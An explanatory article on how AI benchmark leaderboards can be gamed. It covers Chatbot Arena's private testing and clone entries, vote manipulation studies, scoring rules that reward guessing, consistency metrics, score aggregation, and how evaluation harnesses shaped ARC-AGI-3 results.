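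The operators also showed some models much more often than others. On one day, a Google model appeared in 52 (34%) of the 152 contests that the researchers sampled. The highest daily share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

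To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena data helped a lot with similar requests but not with general knowledge. Old data is also more useful because visitors repeat requests, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

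The site's operators also retired a somewhat larger share of open models (88–89%) than of proprietary ones (80%). Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. Retirement can also affect the models that remain. In a simulation with four models, visitors gradually switched from one type of task to another. Retiring one model before the switch changed the final ranking, because its old results still counted but it could no longer compete on the new tasks.

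### The operators' reply

The operators of the site, then called LMArena, disputed many of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They estimated that testing 50 versions, with 3,000 votes each, would raise the best score by only about 11 points. They rejected the simulation's larger numbers because the researchers had chosen how much the versions varied.

The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are fairly close. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical versions, but their formula gives an upper limit. Using m(50) from the table with the same standard error gives about 14.

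They disagree more about the rest of the gain. LMArena argued that any large increase must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. That argument addresses the complaint that the scores are false, but not the complaint that some companies had more attempts than others. A company that can choose from 27 versions has an advantage over one that enters its only version, even if its published score is accurate.

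LMArena replied that any provider could test as many private models as the site had room for, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had tested none before the researchers began their experiments, so the nine tests are weak evidence that access had been equal.

The operators also denied having an "unstated policy", saying that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy published by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, restricted the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But the operators also promised in their reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing one did not.

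Some of the other disagreements have simpler explanations:

- **Identical copies.** LMArena pointed out that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error and complained that the paper omitted them. It was right about the overlap, and the paper now includes the margins.
- **Open models.** LMArena put their share at 40.9% and said the researchers had put it at 8.8%. The low figure counts only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.
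- **Training on Arena data.** LMArena objected that the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9%, which the paper describes as a 112% gain, was on ArenaHard, where no humans vote. Singh and colleagues had relied on the close match between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate how much a model gains from training for it.
- **Exposure.** LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the site for visitors. That is a sensible aim for a website, but it also gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

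### What Arena changed

The operators soon made some of the changes they had promised. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, explicitly allowed all providers to test several versions and introduced a public list of retired models. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often. This should reduce the effect of unequal exposure on ratings, although the companies whose models appear most still collect the most data.

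In September 2025 they added a "preliminary" label for any model that a company had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has received "enough" new votes, a number the rule does not specify. They had originally planned to use the label only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes.

New votes reduce the effect of luck on a rating gradually if the old votes still count. A rating that is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes will still be about 10 points too high after another 1,200, and 2 points too high once the total reaches 12,000. Discarding the votes that the company used to choose the model would remove the excess immediately.

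Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but later than the April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Both require at least 1,000 votes for a rating. A company can have a score on the leaderboard at launch if it offers the model to Arena's visitors and promises to release it more widely within two weeks. It must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model if the company breaks these conditions. The current policy also requires models to be available globally.

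Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, which the current rules follow only in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Testing of a public model can't stop once it begins, and Arena publishes the score; companies can withdraw unreleased versions |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, as long as the site has capacity |
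| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Choose contests that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Selective publication therefore remains possible. Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies try out many versions anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public some influence over which ones they release. Arena could keep this benefit and still publish how many versions a company tested for each entry, as Singh and colleagues suggested. Readers could then estimate how much of a score might be due to luck.

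### Entering the same model several times

Even if Arena published every score, companies would still gain from entering more models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that openly enter several identical or nearly identical models, known as clones. Each clone collects its own votes, so it gives the company another chance to come first by luck. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 models and its chance rises to 36%.

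Clones also change the competition for every other model, which could help or harm the company that enters them. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, this effect is too small to cancel out the benefit of another chance to rank first. Under those conditions, a company benefits from entering another clone whenever its model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of topping a ranking that matters to the company. That ranking could be the overall one or one limited to open-weight or cheap models.

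To estimate the gains, the researchers treated Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places when their company added a single clone. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where the average pair of models had been compared no more than about 30 times. Small changes in rating can move a model many places because the models are so close in quality, and the first-placed model beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

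Arena gives every model a different rank, even when the ratings are too close to separate. Next to each rank, it shows the range of ranks the model could plausibly hold. Careful readers can spot ties from the range, but companies can still advertise the rank.

Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each company must also rank its own models. The operator then corrects the scores:

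corrected score = the lowest of the model's own score and the scores of all models its company ranked above it.

Cohere's two identical copies show how this works. If Cohere had put the copy that scored 1,069 first, its best corrected score would have been 1,069. If it had put the other copy first, both would have received 1,052. Cohere could not have known which copy would score higher, so on average its best score would have been no higher than with one copy, even if the operator hadn't detected that the two were identical.

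Adding models still slightly changes the competition, so the method isn't perfectly resistant to clones, but any remaining advantage shrinks as the number of votes grows. If companies rank their models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores.

Companies may have a reason not to rank their own models correctly. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model could win a ranking. If the company puts the closed model first and that model scores low by chance, the correction pulls the open-weight model down too. The company can avoid this by putting the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues suggest making the correction separately within each ranking, so that a closed model can't affect the ranking of open-weight ones.

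A company may also not know which of its models is better, so another version of the method ignores the company's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models. Private testing could also help a company rank its models before it collects new votes for the public scores. Arena's current policy doesn't ask companies to rank their own models.

### ARC Prize's stricter rules

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, gives submitters much less control. Under *ARC Prize Verified*, its policy in force in November 2026, the foundation chooses which models to test for its main leaderboard and tests them itself, using a single run rather than an average of several. A company therefore can't repeat the official test until it gets a lucky score, but the one result may be unusually good or bad. Averaging a fixed number of runs would reduce this error without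 letting anyone choose among them, but it would cost more and expose the hidden tasks to more queries.

The foundation often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which set how much work the model does before answering. A company can then choose which of these scores to advertise. But the foundation explains any level it leaves out, so readers can compare the advertised score with the others.

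If a model is already public, the foundation publishes its result within 30 days of finishing the test. Otherwise, it publishes within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors can't delay this. There is no deadline for a version that the company never releases, so the publication rule alone wouldn't stop a company from testing many versions and releasing the best. The foundation addresses this by stating in another rule that the tests are "not a development tool" and that companies shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. The rule sets no maximum number of tests, so limiting them depends on the foundation turning requests down. Arena, by contrast, shares conversation data from private tests to help companies improve their models.

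To enter, a commercial API, the service through which customers' software uses a model, must also bring in more than $10 million a month in gross revenue. The foundation says this requirement is meant to ensure "sufficient commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting". That is, a company with many paying customers needs a model that works well on their varied jobs, so it has more to lose by tuning the model only for ARC's puzzles.

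This excludes start-ups and smaller AI companies from the normal route. Academic groups and independent developers usually have no such revenue either. They can enter the Community Leaderboard, where the foundation lightly reviews submissions but doesn't normally verify the scores. The foundation may verify an exceptional entry and move it to the main leaderboard, but only if the full solution is open source, runs from a Kaggle notebook in under 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000 to run. It reimburses up to $2,500 for a new verified high score.

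A small company that wants to keep its system private can use neither route, even though such companies may most need independent proof of their claims. The threshold saves the foundation work and limits how many outside companies receive the hidden tasks. It is less convincing as a safeguard against tuning. Paying customers give a company a reason to build a generally useful model, but a high score also helps attract them, and a large company can afford to pursue both general usefulness and a high score.

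## What different scoring schemes reward

Even when every company gets the same number of attempts, the scoring scheme affects which improvements are worth making. It can also decide which model ranks first, because scoring the same answers differently can reverse the order of two models.

### Human votes

A vote on Arena shows which of two answers a visitor preferred, but not how good either answer was. To turn many such choices into a rating for each model, operators usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

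P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the strengths of models A and B. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. Arena then converts them to the scale used for chess ratings, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's lead in points. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

Scoring by visitors' votes rewards answers preferred by the people who happen to visit, on the requests they happen to type. A narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Visitors can quickly see whether an answer is friendly and well laid out, but checking its facts takes longer, so a developer may gain more from improving presentation than from improving accuracy.

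Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known example. Meta announced a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and not to the version Meta had released. When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the entered version for conversation.

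The rules at the time did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and the entered model had "Experimental" in its name. But the leaderboard had no notice that the result did not apply to the model people could download. In the statement Willison quoted, the operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to change their policy. Arena now requires the tested and released models to be identical, which addresses this part of the problem.

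That requirement doesn't stop a company from tuning the model it releases to please voters. Arena responds with Style Control, which adds measurable features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation, estimates how much they sway voters, and removes their effect from the ratings. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* that the entered version of Maverick fell from second to fifth with Style Control on.

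If length and formatting explained the whole gap between the two versions, the entered version should probably have fallen much further under the correction. Either Meta's tuning had improved something else that voters valued, or it had changed parts of the style that the correction didn't measure, such as enthusiasm. The correction can also take away too much. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and treating length as style gives the model less credit for that information.

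*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to estimate how far someone could move a model up the ranking by voting dishonestly, choosing the requests or entering extra models. Each method raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining chosen requests with extra models raised one by 45.

The 45-place rise is an extreme case, since only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined method. Manipulated votes alone moved 23 models more than ten places, but this took up to 10,000 votes, a tenth of the total. Rises of two or three places needed less than 2% of the votes.

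The researchers did not try any of this on the live site, for ethical reasons. They found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a similar effect there might take hundreds of thousands of false ones. Its coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test data, so they are easier to manipulate.

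The underlying weakness is that a model's rating depends on how its rivals do against one another. Fleisig and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it. Adding or removing a weak candidate can therefore change the order of the strong ones, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking. In the same data, leaving out a whole family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, moved other models by up to four places relative to one another, although part of this is random variation.

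One proposed defence gives more weight to contests won by strong models. It cut the largest rise that extra models could produce from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8. It would therefore prevent the largest rises without making small ones harder. Another proposal, which is meant to limit the effect of chosen requests, groups similar requests and gives each group equal weight.

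### Do votes make models alike?

Developers competing for the same visitors' votes might all end up building similar models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* examines this with a game in which developers divide their investment among abilities such as coding and writing. A developer's payoff is its average win rate against its rivals, minus the cost of the investment. In this game, developers with similar methods tend to build models with similar strengths. When each has an advantage in a different area, they can go on specialising, because an hour of work produces more wins where a developer is already efficient.

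The paper then looks at Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For each developer's best model, the researchers subtracted its overall strength and the general difficulty of each category, which left its relative strengths and weaknesses. Across developers, these profiles were about as similar as would be expected by chance. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak at coding and maths. OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different group.

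Developers caught up where they were behind. Trailing a category's leader by 10 more points was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in a developer's next model. Specialisation grew at first but declined later in the period. But some differences lasted, as 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that vote leaderboards make models interchangeable, but the method subtracts whatever all developers have in common. If every company had made its models chattier to win votes, the profiles would not show it. The paper also doesn't claim that leaderboards caused any of the patterns, since competition and technology developed together.

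Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in overall rating between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and 50th by 66%. Smaller gaps make both honest tuning for voters and manipulation more rewarding. Fleisig and colleagues likewise found that models just below a cluster of close competitors were among the easiest to move in the rankings.

### Right-or-wrong marking

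Most benchmarks with fixed answers give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model therefore maximises its expected score by always guessing, however unsure it is.

Suppose a benchmark of 100 questions ranks models by how many they answer correctly. Two models can each reliably answer 60 of the questions and would have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. The other abstains on those 40 and ranks lower, with 60 right and none wrong.

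Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this marking helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. The problem begins when a model learns from large amounts of text, because some facts follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, the theory predicts that a model at this stage will invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthdays.

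Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but developers choose between versions partly by their benchmark scores, which favour versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a language model as the judge, but under its instructions the judge could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

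Better models won't completely remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, argues that accuracy will therefore never reach 100%.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour a model that makes many more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, so most people looking up facts would be better off with it.

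Scoring that rewards guessing encourages hallucination, but it is harder to say how much. Hallucination rates have fallen a lot since the early models even though most prominent benchmarks still reward guessing, so developers evidently respond to other pressures too, such as complaints from customers.

### Making wrong answers cost something

An operator can discourage guessing by deducting L points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns

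p − L(1 − p)

on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the operator sets

L = t / (1 − t).

The table applies this to the two models in the 100-question example.

| Answering pays above | Penalty | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −44 | 60 |
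| 80% | 4 | −80 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −260 | 60 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties.

The same researchers tested the idea in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave SimpleQA to four leading models of the time and tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

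| Model | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The change lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 percentage points and its error rate by 30. A company that cared about its accuracy ranking would have had to reject it. Under a scoring scheme that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and also raised the scores of the other three models.

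Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. Telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the consistency check raised it to 0.30. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even though they had been told the rule, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

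The check improved scores even when the stated penalty was zero, but in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model can abstain more and also become more accurate.

Some evaluations already penalise errors. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 included a "net score" that adds a point for a correct answer and deducts one for an error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that search a collection of documents before answering. It deducted 4 points for each error, so answering was worthwhile only at a confidence of 80% or more. The researchers did not tell the products about this rule because they wanted to measure how often the products, as sold, decline to answer, not how well they follow scoring instructions.

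Hiding the scoring rule is closer to ordinary use, because customers rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. But a vendor may have decided that its customers would like an answer at 60% confidence, and a hidden threshold of 80% then marks the product down even if its confidence estimates are accurate. Stating the rule is fairer to the vendor, but it also gives developers a new target, since a model could learn to be careful only when it is shown a scoring rule and keep guessing the rest of the time.

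No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They suggest testing each model at several stated penalties, which would at least show whether it can change its behaviour when more is at stake.

### One success, or success every time

A model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so an operator that runs each task several times has to decide how to combine the results. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k tries

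chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k.

If a system has a 70% chance of passing a task on each independent try, it has a 99.8% chance of passing at least once in five tries and a 16.8% chance of passing all five. Terminal-Bench scores the share of all trials that pass, so the system's expected score there would be 70%.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Imagine an erratic model that has a 70% chance on every task, and a steady one that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest:

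| Model | Average of five tries | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Counting the best of several tries rewards developers for making a model try very different approaches. This is useful when something can pick out the successful try, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. Without a checker, the customer has to work out which answer is right. Requiring every try to succeed suits automated jobs where nobody looks at each result.

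*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around the stricter requirement. The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A model has to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total.

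In practice, the researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, would all be correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where c is the number of correct tries and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One wrong try leaves 5 of the 15 possible choices, or a chance of one in three. The score for a family is the product of its four questions' chances. A model that gave 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family would therefore have an accuracy of 96% and a consistency score of only 33%.

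The five leading models scored 96–98% on single tries. Each could answer at least one question in every family, but their average score fell to 86% when all 16 tries had to succeed.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
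| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Opus 5.5, which ranked 12th of the 18 models, was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. The consistency gap is probably more informative for a buyer who plans to automate a job with many steps.

Some of a model's apparent inconsistency comes from questions it gets wrong every time. If its errors had fallen at random, GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.8% accuracy, would have had only about a 70% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Its chance of giving at least one correct answer to a question rose only from 97.8% with one try to 97.9% with four, so it was failing the same questions almost every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost consistency to questions that a model never got right and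 half to answers that varied between tries. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in their test panel had failed it, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday requests. People don't meet the standard either. Four people tried each original question, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the questions in the final set, 91% of their answers were right, but all four people were right on only 63% of the questions. Four people answering once each are not the same as one model answering four times, but the comparison suggests that people also make mistakes on questions considered easy for humans.

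A consistency requirement penalises rare faults heavily. Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its single-try accuracy by at most 1.6 points but its consistency by 4.4 points. Developers therefore have good reason to fix refusals that they could easily overlook under the usual scheme. The requirement also rewards longer reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 63.1% to 80.5% when it reasoned for longer, while its chance of at least one success in a family stayed close to 100%.

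Developers could also have a model answer each question several times in private and submit the most common answer. With p = 0.7, the most common of five private answers is right at least 84% of the time, which raises the chance of five correct final answers in a row from 17% to at least 41%. This takes about five times as much computing. Customers benefit if the product they buy works the same way. If the developer does it only for the test, the score is for a different system from the one customers get, as with Maverick.

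### Averages over many tests

Large benchmarks often combine many tests into one score. The simplest way is to take the mean, which lets a huge gain on one test make up for small deficits on all the others.

Suppose model A scores 80 on each of three tests, and model B scores 78, 78 and 50. A's average is 80 and B's is 68.7. If B's developer trains the model on the third test and raises that score to 100, B's average becomes 85.3 and B takes first place, although A still scores higher on the other two tests.

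*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many component datasets a developer would have to include in training to take a model to first place. It compares four ways of combining scores:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Median:** the middle score when a model's results are put in order.
- **Pairwise majority:** the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.
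- **Mean win rate:** the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

The researchers applied these rules to published results for 22 models on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. They treated each model in turn as the one its developer wanted to promote. The table gives the number of datasets the median model needed.

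| Rule | MMLU (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest scoring scheme to manipulate because the size of a win doesn't matter. Raising a score on one dataset from 50 to 100 helps no more than raising it just past the best rival's, so a developer has to improve on almost every dataset.

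Models near the top need much less help to reach first place than the median model does, and their developers have the most to gain. On MMLU, two models besides the leader could have reached first place by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by mean score, but none could have when ranked by mean win rate.

The calculation assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and doesn't lower its scores elsewhere, and that rivals don't respond. Those assumptions all favour the developer, so real manipulation would probably take more datasets. But the calculation also assumes that training on one dataset doesn't help with the others. Subjects in MMLU share a multiple-choice format, and in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice at that format raised scores even when the training included no test questions. A developer might therefore gain on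 dozens of subjects at once without training on any of their test sets.

The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software found exact answers for both benchmarks.

Mean win rate has a serious drawback too, because a model's score depends on which other models are in the ranking. HELM, a Stanford University evaluation project, originally adopted it because its tests used different kinds of score that made little sense to average. In 2025 a new HELM leaderboard used the mean score instead, partly because of this drawback and partly because tiny differences in score could change a model's win rate.

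When there are no ties, mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count. An operator that adopts it to discourage training on the tests therefore also gets the weakness that Fleisig and colleagues found in vote rankings, where extra entries can change the order of the models above them. Comparing every model with a fixed group of reference models would prevent that, but the operator would have to replace the group as models improved, because new models that beat every reference on every test would tie.

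## Who supplies the harness

The harness around a model can affect its score more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differed by about 7 points between two harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, one model scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same public games in three different harnesses. Benchmark operators therefore have to decide whether to supply the harness or let submitters bring their own.

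### What a harness decides

A language model by itself keeps no memory between requests. For each action an agent takes, the harness sends the model a prompt with the instructions, some record of the work so far and the tools it may use. The model replies with an action, the harness carries it out, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times.

The record of earlier work is often the hardest part to get right. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long job the harness has to leave out some of that record. It might delete the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or save notes in files that the model can open later.

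Tools can change what a task tests. A model that can run code may write a program to search for a solution instead of reasoning its way to one. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, models get no extra tools unless the published settings for a test list them. Web search stays off because it could leak hidden tasks.

The harness also determines what happens when a request fails. ARC Prize sometimes can't complete a test at a high reasoning level because requests keep timing out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks in an incomplete run as wrong, so an unreliable service can lower a capable model's score.

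Time limits on a benchmark favour faster models. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A limit of one hour per task would probably widen the gap in scores.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar game by playing it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a set of legal actions at each turn. The agent is not told the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but at first the agent sees only coloured cells and has to discover which ones move and what ends the level.

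ARC Prize has published 25 of the games for anyone to play. It tests leading models on other games that are semi-private, meaning that outside model providers receive them during testing but the public doesn't.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 40. An agent that finishes in 40 or fewer gets full credit, and one that takes more gets less. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding the baseline.

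This rule does not penalise thinking. An agent that reasons for an hour and then finishes in 40 moves scores as well as one that plays the same moves immediately, so the score favours planning over quick experiments. The official harness gives models no information about how ARC Prize will score them, so a model may explore more freely than it would if its instructions included the fact that each action counts.

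OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester scored 48%. The average is below 100% partly because the baseline ignores people who failed to finish a level, and about half of those who did finish took more actions than the median.

### Two settings that tripled a score

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51%. ARC Prize later studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. It found three recurring errors in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

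In July, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved a long-standing mathematical problem and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked through Sol's attempts and traced much of the low score to the harness.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

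Suppose a model presses a blue switch, a blue door opens, and the model infers that each switch opens the door of the same colour. On the next turn, its context includes the move, but includes the conclusion only if the model wrote it in a note. Late in a long game, the harness may have deleted the move as well, and a model that wrote no note has to discover the rule again.

OpenAI ran the public games through its Responses API, the service it recommends to developers, with two settings turned on. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

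OpenAI ran this test on its own model and reported only the combined effect of the two settings, which may not have contributed equally. The result also applies to public games, which developers can study. Even so, the model was the same in both conditions, so its ability can't explain why the score tripled. Some of the errors ARC Prize found in earlier models may also have come from a harness that kept erasing their reasoning.

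### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day the model launched. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these were the two features that OpenAI had tested in July.

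| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than its best score in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran each test once, so small gaps between Provider Adapter scores, such as 98.4% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

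Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with private reasoning turned off as it did with reasoning set to low. This may be because, with private reasoning off, the model works through more of the problem in visible notes, which this harness keeps. On the low setting, it may reason privately and then lose the results. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation.

The 61.5-point gain at "none" also suggests that preserved private reasoning isn't the whole explanation, since there should have been little of it to preserve. Summarising the history instead of relying on the model's chosen notes may have mattered just as much.

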